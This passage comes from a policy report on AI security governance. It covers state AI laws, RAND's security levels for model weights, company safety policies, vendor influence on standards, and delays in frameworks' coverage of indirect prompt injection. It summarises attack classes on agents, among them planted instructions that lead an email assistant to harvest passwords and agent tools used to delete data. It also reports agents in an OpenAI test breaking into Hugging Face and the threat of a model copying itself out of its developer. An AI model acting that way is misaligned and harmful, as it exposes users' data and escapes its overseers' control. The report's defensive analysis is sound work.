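
NIST's voluntary work on agents could take a similar path. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part in the Initiative early, before its standards influence purchasing requirements and regulators' decisions. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect courts to use a NIST standard to judge whether a company was careless, and insurers to use it to decide whom to cover. Their prediction is plausible, but it concerns future guidance for agents.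 A court could also find that a general framework reveals little about whether a particular product was secure.

States can require companies to address outside frameworks and standards without waiting for federal agencies. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their own safety frameworks. These must explain how the developers take account of national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. The law doesn't require developers to use ATLAS, OWASP or any particular NIST document.

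Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For example, if a developer promises to test every agent against the techniques in ATLAS, the state can enforce that promise even though ATLAS is a voluntary catalogue. This rule may encourage lawyers to keep such promises vague. Large developers must also describe their use of outside assessors, but the law does not generally require them to pass an independent security audit.

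Other California bills have included more formal roles for outsiders. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private organisations certify AI systems and giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced the same year, proposed a public register and rules of conduct for AI auditors. Such measures would make it especially important for auditors to test with up-to-date attacks.

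Texas's HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through adversarial testing or red teaming. It also has a defence if it finds the violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Profile covers prompt injection and data poisoning among many other risks, so this general AI law gives companies an indirect reason to consider these attacks.

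Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained a comparable defence for companies that found and corrected a violation. The defence named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025, before its main duties took effect, so the original text shows how lawmakers use frameworks but may not reflect what companies must do now. The Act was mainly about discrimination in important decisions, and following either document wouldn't show that a system could resist a hacker.

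The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is further from law than any of these state measures. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit, although Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor finds serious problems at one of the six companies, the accord gives the government no legal power to make the company fix them.

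## How did RAND's security levels reach company policies and government codes?

In 2024 RAND defined five levels of security for AI models, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop. AI companies began using the levels in their safety policies, although no standards committee had approved them. Google DeepMind now uses them to set its security goals. Anthropic mentions only the fourth level, which it recommends for the whole industry. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI cites RAND's report but doesn't require any of its levels.

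### Why weights are worth stealing

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to any input. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. The thief still needs the model's architecture, or basic design, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments. The developer cannot filter the thief's requests or cut off access, and the thief may be able to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests.

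Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. They can fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes a large transfer that is easier to notice, and most employees can work with a model without being able to copy it. An engineer, by contrast, could memorize the architecture. Guarding the weights is pointless once the developer has published them.

RAND's report deals only with the theft of model weights. It leaves out data poisoning and includes prompt injection only where it makes a system run code. In the email assistant example, the stranger steals passwords without touching the weights, so a model with perfectly guarded weights could still follow the hidden line. A company therefore also needs something like ATLAS or OWASP's lists.

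### 38 routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, such as by finding a less protected copy. The others are AI-specific attacks, spying on data or isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The physical attacks range from planting a small device to a military takeover of the building. Some of the tools are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

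The researchers consulted ATT&CK and ATLAS but used neither to organise their list, because they wanted to focus on theft and to reach readers outside the security industry. Their standard of proof was slightly looser than ATT&CK's. Most attacks on the list have succeeded against real systems. RAND also included some that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said had happened but for which there was no public evidence.

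Much of the report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six people who worked on information security for governments. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, co-wrote the report, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page on the company's website.

The experts scored how feasible each attack was for five groups of attackers, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They then suggested changes to provisional scores and discussed them at workshops. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final scores are the researchers' judgement of where opinion centred.

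The researchers used the scores to help decide which security level each defence belongs in. If an attack scored above 1 for a group, the level meant to stop that group should include a defence against that attack. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker groups but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company needs defences against them only at the fourth or fifth level. The researchers then adjusted the levels with the experts, for example to add backup defences.

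### What each level asks for

The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 should also have everything in levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; logs of access; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights stored only on servers; mandatory outside security reviews |
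| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

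Some of these measures come from government rules. SL3 includes NIST's requirements for defence contractors (SP 800-171), and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that given to top-secret information.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over the details of SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5, which makes those levels a much less reliable guide than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

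RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other four levels. A system at those levels "can likely thwart" the relevant attacks, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before RAND finished its report. In such policies, companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. RAND noted that these policies often defined the required security by which attackers it should stop, but lacked concrete plans for the measures needed to stop them. RAND designed its security levels to fill that gap.

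Anthropic had its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, especially on insiders. Reducing insider risk is a key goal of SL3. Anthropic initially excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop, but in May 2025 it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog now attached to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons risk Anthropic was considering required many people to get access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to give them that access than theft was, and that few employees could steal the model. However, one thief could publish the weights for everyone, so the argument depends on such thefts being rare.

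Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought every leading developer should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that RAND's SL4 became one of the industry-wide recommendations, and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing protections.

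In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can either replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons or automate the work of top research teams in fields such as AI. Anthropic's own plans are less definite. For the weapons threshold, it promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3, and for automated research, it promises ambitious research projects on security.

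Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies could set the pace. This argument is reasonable when several companies have similar models, because a thief could steal from the one with the weakest security. It is much weaker when one company has a clear lead, since only that company's model is worth stealing. Anthropic allows for this case and will delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

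### Google DeepMind's level "2+"

Google DeepMind has adopted more of RAND's vocabulary. It published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and added recommended security levels for particular dangerous abilities in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (Google DeepMind, 2026) explains that its security level numbers refer to RAND's goals and principles but not to the specific measures RAND lists for each level. Google can justify this by citing RAND's report, which calls those measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

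Version 3.1 also introduced "Security Level 2+", which RAND doesn't have. It adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2, while RAND covers both groups at SL3. The extra measures may include background checks, a team that watches for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. Google keeps some of the stricter measures for its own level 3, such as preventing anyone from accessing the weights on their own.

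Google recommends level 2+ for models that could give substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, high-impact cyberattacks, or large-scale manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for models that could fully automate its AI research teams' work. It doesn't recommend level 5 for any model.

The reasons given are partly economic. For example, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that could help with cyberattacks. But it expects defenders to use AI too, and concludes that more security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

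Google can make an exception and accept security below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer used this exception, they could all stay at the same low level and call it adequate.

Google also applies the levels to the threat of a model copying itself out of the company, which they were not designed for. RAND's framework assumes human attackers, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the OpenAI test were already running on the developer's systems. Google acknowledges the poor fit but uses RAND's framework because it knows of no more useful one.

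### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its security commitments apply to the most capable of these models. Independent experts drafted the code in several rounds. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, mainly simplified the structure and added detail. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared that draft's 16 safety and security commitments with what leading companies had already promised in their policies. The final code followed on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

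In the final text, the European Commission asks each company that signs to set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company should expect given its models' abilities. This is RAND's method of defining security by the attacker, and the two compulsory groups resemble those in SL3. But the commitment doesn't specify how skilled or well funded the attackers are, so two companies could name the same groups and prepare for very different attacks.

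An appendix lists security measures. A company may replace some of them with alternatives that achieve the same objective, but it must justify the change. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

In its part on reporting, the code requires a company that signs it to explain to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, how its measures meet its goal and how far they match international standards or other relevant guidance. The only example given is RAND's report. A citation is the weakest form of government adoption, though this one is part of a reporting requirement.

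### Preparing for SL5

One objection to RAND's scale is that its top level may be useless to a company that cannot reach it. RAND replies that companies should start early because some of the work will take years. For example, an existing data centre may not be suitable for complete isolation.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which companies have to plan years ahead, and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first version, from March 2026, has 43 controls in 10 groups. It is an overlay for SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that US federal agencies must use. The overlay format would make the standard easier for a government to adopt, although an overlay written by outsiders has no official force.

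RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends this method to the ideas behind the models, listing 44 ways to steal them and again proposing five security levels. Ideas are harder to protect than weights because a useful technique can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company that reached SL5 for its weights could still lose knowledge that would help a rival train a similar model.

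### Can anyone check a company's level?

An assessor can easily confirm that a company uses multifactor authentication, but would have much more trouble confirming that it could stop a criminal syndicate, let alone an intelligence agency. The absence of a known theft proves little, because the most skilled intruders often stay hidden for years.

Stopping most attacks is also a weak guarantee because even a small chance of success adds up over many tries. RAND warns that its feasibility scores are for a single operation, and its SL4 attackers include states that can each run more than 100 such operations a year.

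RAND's lists of measures partly answer this objection, since an assessor can inspect storage, permissions and the number of independent security layers. At SL4, testers also try to steal the weights, which is the closest thing to a direct test. But private testers can only approximate the tools of a leading intelligence agency, so a credible test of the top two levels would probably need government help. Google adopted the goals without the specific measures, which makes checking harder because the measures are the part of RAND's scale that an assessor could inspect most easily.

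Outsiders currently have little information about how secure AI companies are. In *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website about protecting data centres and weights, the speaker had to estimate the security level that AI companies had reached because it was "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but the review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its defences work. Anthropic also plans outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which describe its security measures. It requires those reviewers to have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, so they may not be well suited to judging a data centre's security.

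The EU code goes further by requiring a company that signs it to give the AI Office any available reports from independent security reviews, subject to confidentiality. In a separate study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, RAND identified clear requirements, a capable lead institution, verification and enforcement as the four foundations of a working system. RAND's security levels provide a first version of the requirements.

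### When companies rewrite their own rules

A company can also weaken its policy when a promise becomes inconvenient. Anthropic reduced its commitments in May 2025 and February 2026, and its board can approve such changes without outside consent. Anthropic publishes a changelog, so outsiders can see exactly what it removed. Google's revision made its policy stricter by raising the recommended security for three kinds of dangerous ability to level 2+.

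California's SB 53 could make some of these promises more durable, because it lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework. The law probably does little to bind Anthropic to SL4, because SL4 is a recommendation to the industry rather than a promise by the company, and Anthropic covers the state's requirements in separate documents.

A company can still lower its Security Goal under the EU code, but the change is harder to hide from the regulator. Companies generally have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months and explain what changed and why. The AI Office would see the lower goal, but the public might never learn of it because the company could send the report privately.

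## What do vendors contribute, and how much influence do they have?

Vendors report many of the attacks in the public catalogues, provide experts for the committees and fund part of the work. On the committee writing the EU's AI standards, company employees and consultants made up 55% of the members that one campaign group could identify. It is much harder to show that a vendor changed a text to suit itself than to show that vendors took part, because that committee keeps its working drafts confidential.

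### What vendors give and what they may gain

Companies that build or protect AI systems see many attacks before anyone else does, and they have the staff to study them. Microsoft's tests of its own products became case studies in ATLAS, and HiddenLayer's researchers supplied one of the four OpenClaw cases. Two of the six people who wrote the NIST taxonomy worked at Cisco. Developers also let outsiders attack their models with the usual filters switched off, which is hard to arrange without their help. Company fees help fund ETSI, MLCommons and CoSAI, and sponsors support OWASP.

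In return, a vendor may learn early what a standard will require. Experts in the EU working group saw a text of the AI Act's security standard about 15 months before the public did, so a company with an employee in the group could start planning its products and paperwork earlier. The later rewrite of the text may have wasted some of that planning.

A vendor can also gain customers. Being credited in a catalogue is free advertising. Once the catalogue names a problem, buyers can also ask every supplier how it handles that problem, and a company that already sells a solution has an advantage.

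Critics worry most that vendors will win lighter requirements, but vendors have conflicting interests, which the label "industry" hides. A company that sells a model or a recruitment program saves money if a standard requires little, so it might weaken the text. A company that sells security products earns more if the standard requires a lot, especially in the area its products cover, and might add measures that few customers need.

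### Zenity's entries in ATLAS

Zenity, the agent-security company that helped MITRE add 15 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS in September 2025, is a good example of the second kind. In its own account of the first ATLAS update of 2026, Zenity lists five more techniques:

| Identifier | Technique | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0096 | AI Service API | Hides malicious activity in normal traffic to an AI service |
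| AML.T0098 | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Uses an agent to collect passwords and keys from the tools it can reach |
| AML.T0099 | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | Plants false or hostile material where an agent will retrieve it |
| AML.T0100 | AI Agent Clickbait | Designs a page that lures an AI browser into clicking a link or copying code |
| AML.T0101 | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Uses an agent's tools to delete data |

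Some of these describe real gaps. In the email example, the stranger harvests credentials through an agent's tool by having the assistant search for messages that mention passwords. MITRE's own OpenClaw investigation also found that an agent could destroy data without anyone's approval.

Clickbait is a less convincing addition. Zenity presents it as a new class of attack, but its first example is hidden instructions in a web page's code, which NIST already calls indirect prompt injection in its taxonomy. Zenity's longer example, about a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's page and downloads a file, is hypothetical. The new part is mainly the idea of designing visible buttons and links to mislead a machine. That may deserve an entry, but counting it as a wholly separate danger overstates how many kinds of attack there are.

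The company also contributed a case study of SesameOp, a backdoor that received an attacker's orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for software developers. Zenity says it worked from publicly documented research. Microsoft's incident responders had published the discovery in November 2025, and Zenity put the known attack into ATLAS's format, which is useful because analysts can then compare it with other attacks.

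If all 20 techniques and sub-techniques from the two releases are still in ATLAS, they make up about 11% of the 178 in version 2026.07, a large share for one company. MITRE's credit for the September release and Zenity's account of the later one both describe a collaboration, and Zenity says only that its contributions "shaped" the new techniques. Neither account shows who wrote which entry, or what MITRE changed or rejected.

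Zenity is open about the commercial use of its work. On the same page, it says buyers increasingly look for alignment with frameworks as a sign of quality. It lists what buyers assess in a security product, including whether the product links its alerts to ATLAS techniques and shows how agents behave. The page ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Zenity also suggests that companies measure their progress by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques they monitor. Every new technique for agents would then lower the score of a company without a product that detects it.

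Vendor involvement probably affects which threats the entries emphasize, but it doesn't make the entries false. Attacks on working agents, which Zenity's products address, are now divided into many narrow entries. A company that checks suspicious training data might have divided data poisoning just as finely. MITRE can correct for this by inviting contributors with other specialities and merging overlapping entries.

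### The terms of entry

The organisations offer companies quite different ways in, and a fee does not always buy a vote.

| Route | What it costs | Who votes | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense | Private funding from participants; anyone can propose an ATLAS entry free | No vote by outsiders on ATLAS entries | MITRE |
| OWASP sponsorship | A sponsorship fee; volunteers take part free | Practitioners, on the LLM list | Project leaders and volunteers |
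| CoSAI | A sponsorship fee; technical contributors need not pay | Sponsors, through the governing board | Technical groups within the project |
| MLCommons | A membership fee for companies | Members | Working groups |
| ETSI | A fee that rises with a company's turnover | Members in committee, with more votes for those that pay more; national bodies on European Standards | The technical committee |
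| CEN-CENELEC, through a national body | Whatever the national body charges | National bodies | The working group |
| CEN-CENELEC, as a liaison organisation | About $700 a year for each working group, in OWASP's case | No vote | The working group, which can accept or reject a liaison's proposals |

At ETSI, voting power is directly linked to money, though national bodies had the final vote on the AI security baseline. In CEN and CENELEC, a company has no vote of its own, so it has to persuade the national committee that decides its country's position or draft text that the working group will accept.

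For most organisations the fee matters less than the staff time. A company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for several years as part of the job. OWASP's place on the EU committee depended at first on one volunteer. The European Commission acknowledges, in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the length of the process and the cost of taking part are among the main difficulties for organisations representing consumers, workers and small companies. The EU gives them grants to compensate. On average, the consumer group ANEC gets €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC gets €366,000, but the grants have to cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery.

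### Who sits on JTC 21?

JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one for *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards, searched social media and read public documents.

*Setting the rules of their own game* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) identified 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Representatives of civil society organisations made up 9%. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM and two from Amazon. Another four corporate representatives had links to the Chinese company Huawei.

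The list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. Even if the total was exactly 200, the researchers missed 57 people. The corporate share would fall to 39% if none of the 57 worked for a company or a consultancy, and rise to 68% if all of them did. The count shows that industry has a large presence, but doesn't prove that it has a majority.

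The European Commission has given two different answers on industry's share of participants. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Its later reply to the Ombudsman cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

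How consultants were classified could explain much of the difference. Without the 24 consultants, companies had only 38% of the members on the Observatory's list. If the questionnaire let consultants describe themselves as independent, both claims could be true of the same committee. Answering was also voluntary, and people who care about diversity may have been more willing to do it. Only registered users of the platform can see the results, so outsiders can't check either explanation.

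A consultant's independence depends on who the client is, and that is usually secret. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that seemingly unconnected experts had supported the same point and only later turned out to be working for the same large technology companies. Counting participants by job title would not reveal such ties, though the evidence for them here is anecdotal and comes from unnamed sources.

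Classifying contributors by employer can also overstate industry's contribution. Rob van der Veer would count as industry because of his employer, although the material he contributed came from OWASP.

Multinational companies have another advantage, since they can join the national committees of several countries at once. The Observatory obtained membership figures for three of these committees. Corporate interests accounted for 56% of the experts in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. The Observatory also reports that Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21. Delegation leaders present the national position rather than simply voting as their employers would like, but they may have some room for judgement when a compromise comes up during a meeting.

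All these figures describe the whole committee or a national group. Working Group 5, which is writing the security standard, may have a different mix of members. People who understand attacks on AI are more likely than most to work for a vendor.

### The case for industry experts

The Commission and the standards bodies defend the system on three grounds: expertise, consensus and openness.

Vendors' expertise is a strong argument for involving them in security standards. The European Commission says that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes highly technical people who know the industry. It adds that private companies are the main users of harmonised standards, so it is reasonable for these companies to help write them. A committee of lawyers and consumer advocates could hardly have specified a test for poisoned training data. The argument is weaker when the people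 writing a standard have to decide how much risk is acceptable to others, such as job applicants, because engineers have no special authority on that question.

The consensus rule gives small groups some protection, because a single union or consumer expert can hold up a provision that a dozen companies want. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group. But a vendor can use the same rule to resist a strict requirement, and a company that doesn't want a standard yet may benefit from the delay alone.

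The standards bodies point out that anyone can apply to join through a national body and that every draft goes to a public enquiry. In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC say they have done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. People can use these channels to follow the timetable, but not to find out who proposed a clause.

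Some of the criticism is weaker than it first appears. The Observatory objects that Microsoft sponsored and hosted a JTC 21 meeting in Dublin in February 2024, but providing a free meeting room is poor evidence of control over a text. The European Commission replied that the Irish standards body was the host and could choose the venue, and that the next meeting was held at a university in Bath.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

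In May 2025 the Observatory asked the Commission for the names of the employers of JTC 21's experts and for one working group's agendas and minutes. In August the Commission replied that it held no such documents. Commission officials can see only which national body appointed each expert on the committee's online platform. The Observatory then took its case to the European Ombudsman.

The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, with the Commission responsible for monitoring how standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such standards. The Observatory argued that the same principles should also apply to the drafting. It wanted the public to know the experts' employers and the consultants'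 clients, and to be able to read minutes and working documents.

The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, sending a list of questions and asking to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail but argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On this view, the Court's ruling on access doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The Commission added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

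When the Commission replied, the Official Journal had not yet cited any AI Act standard. Arthur Cox reports that the Journal has since cited the quality management standard. The Commission's reasoning therefore now gives the public a strong claim to read that standard, but still leaves the history of its text secret.

The Commission also declined to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a good reason to admit people with an interest, but it doesn't justify hiding the interest, since a rule that experts must name their employers and clients would exclude nobody. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct currently forbids participants from revealing who said what, or who they work for, without consent.

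The Commission puts more trust in supervision. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. They found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the standards' structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. Five of the seven observers come from the unit that oversees the AI Act. The Commission describes two observers as less active, including the one from the unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy. Supervision may therefore be weaker on technical security questions than on legal ones.

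On 30 April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission can legally require more transparency from the standards bodies. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the AI standards are developed. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply, but the request puts public pressure on it while EU legislators are considering new rules for standards.

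The Commission proposed those rules in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and new duties on transparency. The public would get free access to standards written under EU law. The proposal would also allow wider use of specifications from outside the formal system and let other organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised.

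AI security could easily meet both descriptions. A body like OWASP might then have a more direct route into EU standards, but so might a vendor coalition like CoSAI. Much would depend on whether the EU asked outside bodies to follow the same rules on balance and disclosure as CEN and CENELEC. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree.

### From a seat to a sentence

A convincing case that a vendor influenced a text needs a dated proposal from the vendor, the wording before and after it, and some reason to think the committee would not have made the change anyway. ATLAS comes closest to meeting this test, because MITRE publishes each version and has credited Zenity. JTC 21's proposals and earlier wordings are confidential. Influence is easiest to prove where the process is most open, and a lack of proof from a closed committee doesn't show that its members had no influence.

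In the best available test of corporate power in JTC 21, large technology companies did not get the outcome they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that they were promoting ISO/IEC standards, which often conflict with the AI Act. If one of these, ISO/IEC 42001, had been adopted, companies already using it would not have had to learn a second system. But the Commission wanted a new text, EN 18286, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 covers risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. Small Business Standards, a small-business association, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286.

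That result shows the Commission can block a text the largest companies are said to prefer, but not who wrote the individual requirements in EN 18286. The security standard has not yet had its final assessment.

The British Code provides weaker evidence of vendor influence. The UK government removed the Code's recommendation of red teaming after a consultation in which companies could comment. Some vendors would have welcomed the change, but others sell red teaming and had good reason to oppose it. Without the individual responses, it is unclear whether vendors caused the change.

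A proposal's content is a better guide to its merits than who submitted it. Vendors sometimes ask for rules that would burden them. For example, Anthropic and Microsoft requested a wider definition of a security incident, which could expose their own products to more reports. Self-interest may still play a part, since a clear definition also spares a company from guessing what counts as an incident.

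### Who pays the evaluators?

Testers depend on vendors even more than committees do. A committee can write a standard without a particular company, but nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission. Three of the testers described earlier have quite different arrangements:

| Evaluator | Income | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, investigating OpenAI | Donations; no fee, but free use of models worth about $400,000 | OpenAI admitted the investigators for six days and set the dates they could cover | METR published a report; OpenAI could remove non-public information |
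| Gray Swan, running its contest | A company that sells AI security services | Developers could turn off their filters at its request | Gray Swan published the rates but only 95 of 2,679 collected attacks |
| Irregular, testing for developers | A company whose customers include the developers | The developers supply the models | The developers informed the public separately, one as late as September |

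METR can criticise OpenAI without losing a fee, but it might lose future access. It still published unflattering findings, which is reasonable evidence of its independence in this case.

Gray Swan's position invites more suspicion, because Anthropic proposed the contest and Anthropic's models then did best. But rigging the result would have been difficult, because the models' names were hidden, prize money was on offer and two government institutes had the full data. The choice of scenarios could still have favoured one company's training methods by accident.

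Irregular has the weakest position of the three. A developer that dislikes its conduct can cut off both its income and its access. The public learned of its containment failures only when each developer chose to disclose them. A contract could fix this disclosure problem by requiring the tester to notify an authority or publish a notice within a set time.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed to embedding outside evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator might have helped OpenAI act on the early warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The benefit would depend on whether evaluators can read training and test records without asking each time, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, since without that right they would mainly be giving private advice.

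### MITRE and the CVE contract

A nonprofit that avoids vendors' money may depend on a government instead, and that funding can nearly lapse with little warning, as happened with MITRE's CVE list. On 15 April 2025 a MITRE vice president, Yosry Barsoum, warned the list's board that the contract paying for it would expire the next day. Security teams around the world use CVE numbers to make sure they are discussing the same flaw, so an interruption would have affected them too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment.

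The scare led members of the CVE board to announce a nonprofit foundation that could run the list without relying on a single government. In May 2025 ENISA opened a European vulnerability database, which it had already been developing under an EU law.

CISA argued in September 2025 for keeping the list in public hands, mainly because a software company may want to hide a flaw that its customers need to know about. The same argument applies to the register of AI vulnerabilities that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network have proposed, since vendors who funded it would be paying to publicise faults in their own products. If a single agency funded the register instead, one budget decision could close it.

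ATLAS's funding is a little better protected than the CVE list's because private members pay for the Secure AI project, which has produced much of ATLAS's recent growth. The drawback is that those members also help choose which attacks the project studies.

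## How late do the frameworks arrive, what do they miss, and do they help?

OWASP listed indirect prompt injection five months after researchers first described it, while CEN and CENELEC took 39 months to define it in a public draft. The frameworks differ on whether an accident can count as prompt injection, and several give little help with an AI agent that does damage without any attacker. It is unclear how much following a framework reduces successful attacks, because download counts and coverage studies don't measure that.

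### From a paper to a draft standard

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the system's own user. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that a stranger could plant hostile instructions in material the system would later retrieve. They steered Microsoft's Bing Chat using web page text that was invisible to human readers. They also anticipated the email assistant example, including a hostile message that spreads between mailboxes, and warned that effective defences were lacking.

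OWASP (2023) named the attack and linked to the paper in a draft of its first LLM list, dated 1 July 2023. A month later, version 1.0 (OWASP, 2023) ranked prompt injection first and described its direct and indirect forms. MITRE created the ATLAS entry on 25 October, and NIST followed in January 2024 with the 2023 edition of its taxonomy. The table gives each delay in calendar months from the paper's publication.

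| Date | Document | Months since the paper | Treatment of indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OWASP's draft list | 5 | Names it and recommends defences |
| August 2023 | OWASP's list, version 1.0 | 6 | Includes it in the top-ranked risk |
| October 2023 | ATLAS | 8 | Describes it as a sub-technique |
| January 2024 | NIST's taxonomy, 2023 edition | 11 | Describes it and discusses defences |
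| January 2025 | UK Code | 23 | Requires minimal permissions and resistance to adversarial attacks, without a provision on this one |
| December 2025 | EN 304 223 | 34 | Mentions it in the introduction; has the same general requirements |
| May 2026 | prEN 18282 (draft) | 39 | Defines it, with about a page on threats to generative models |

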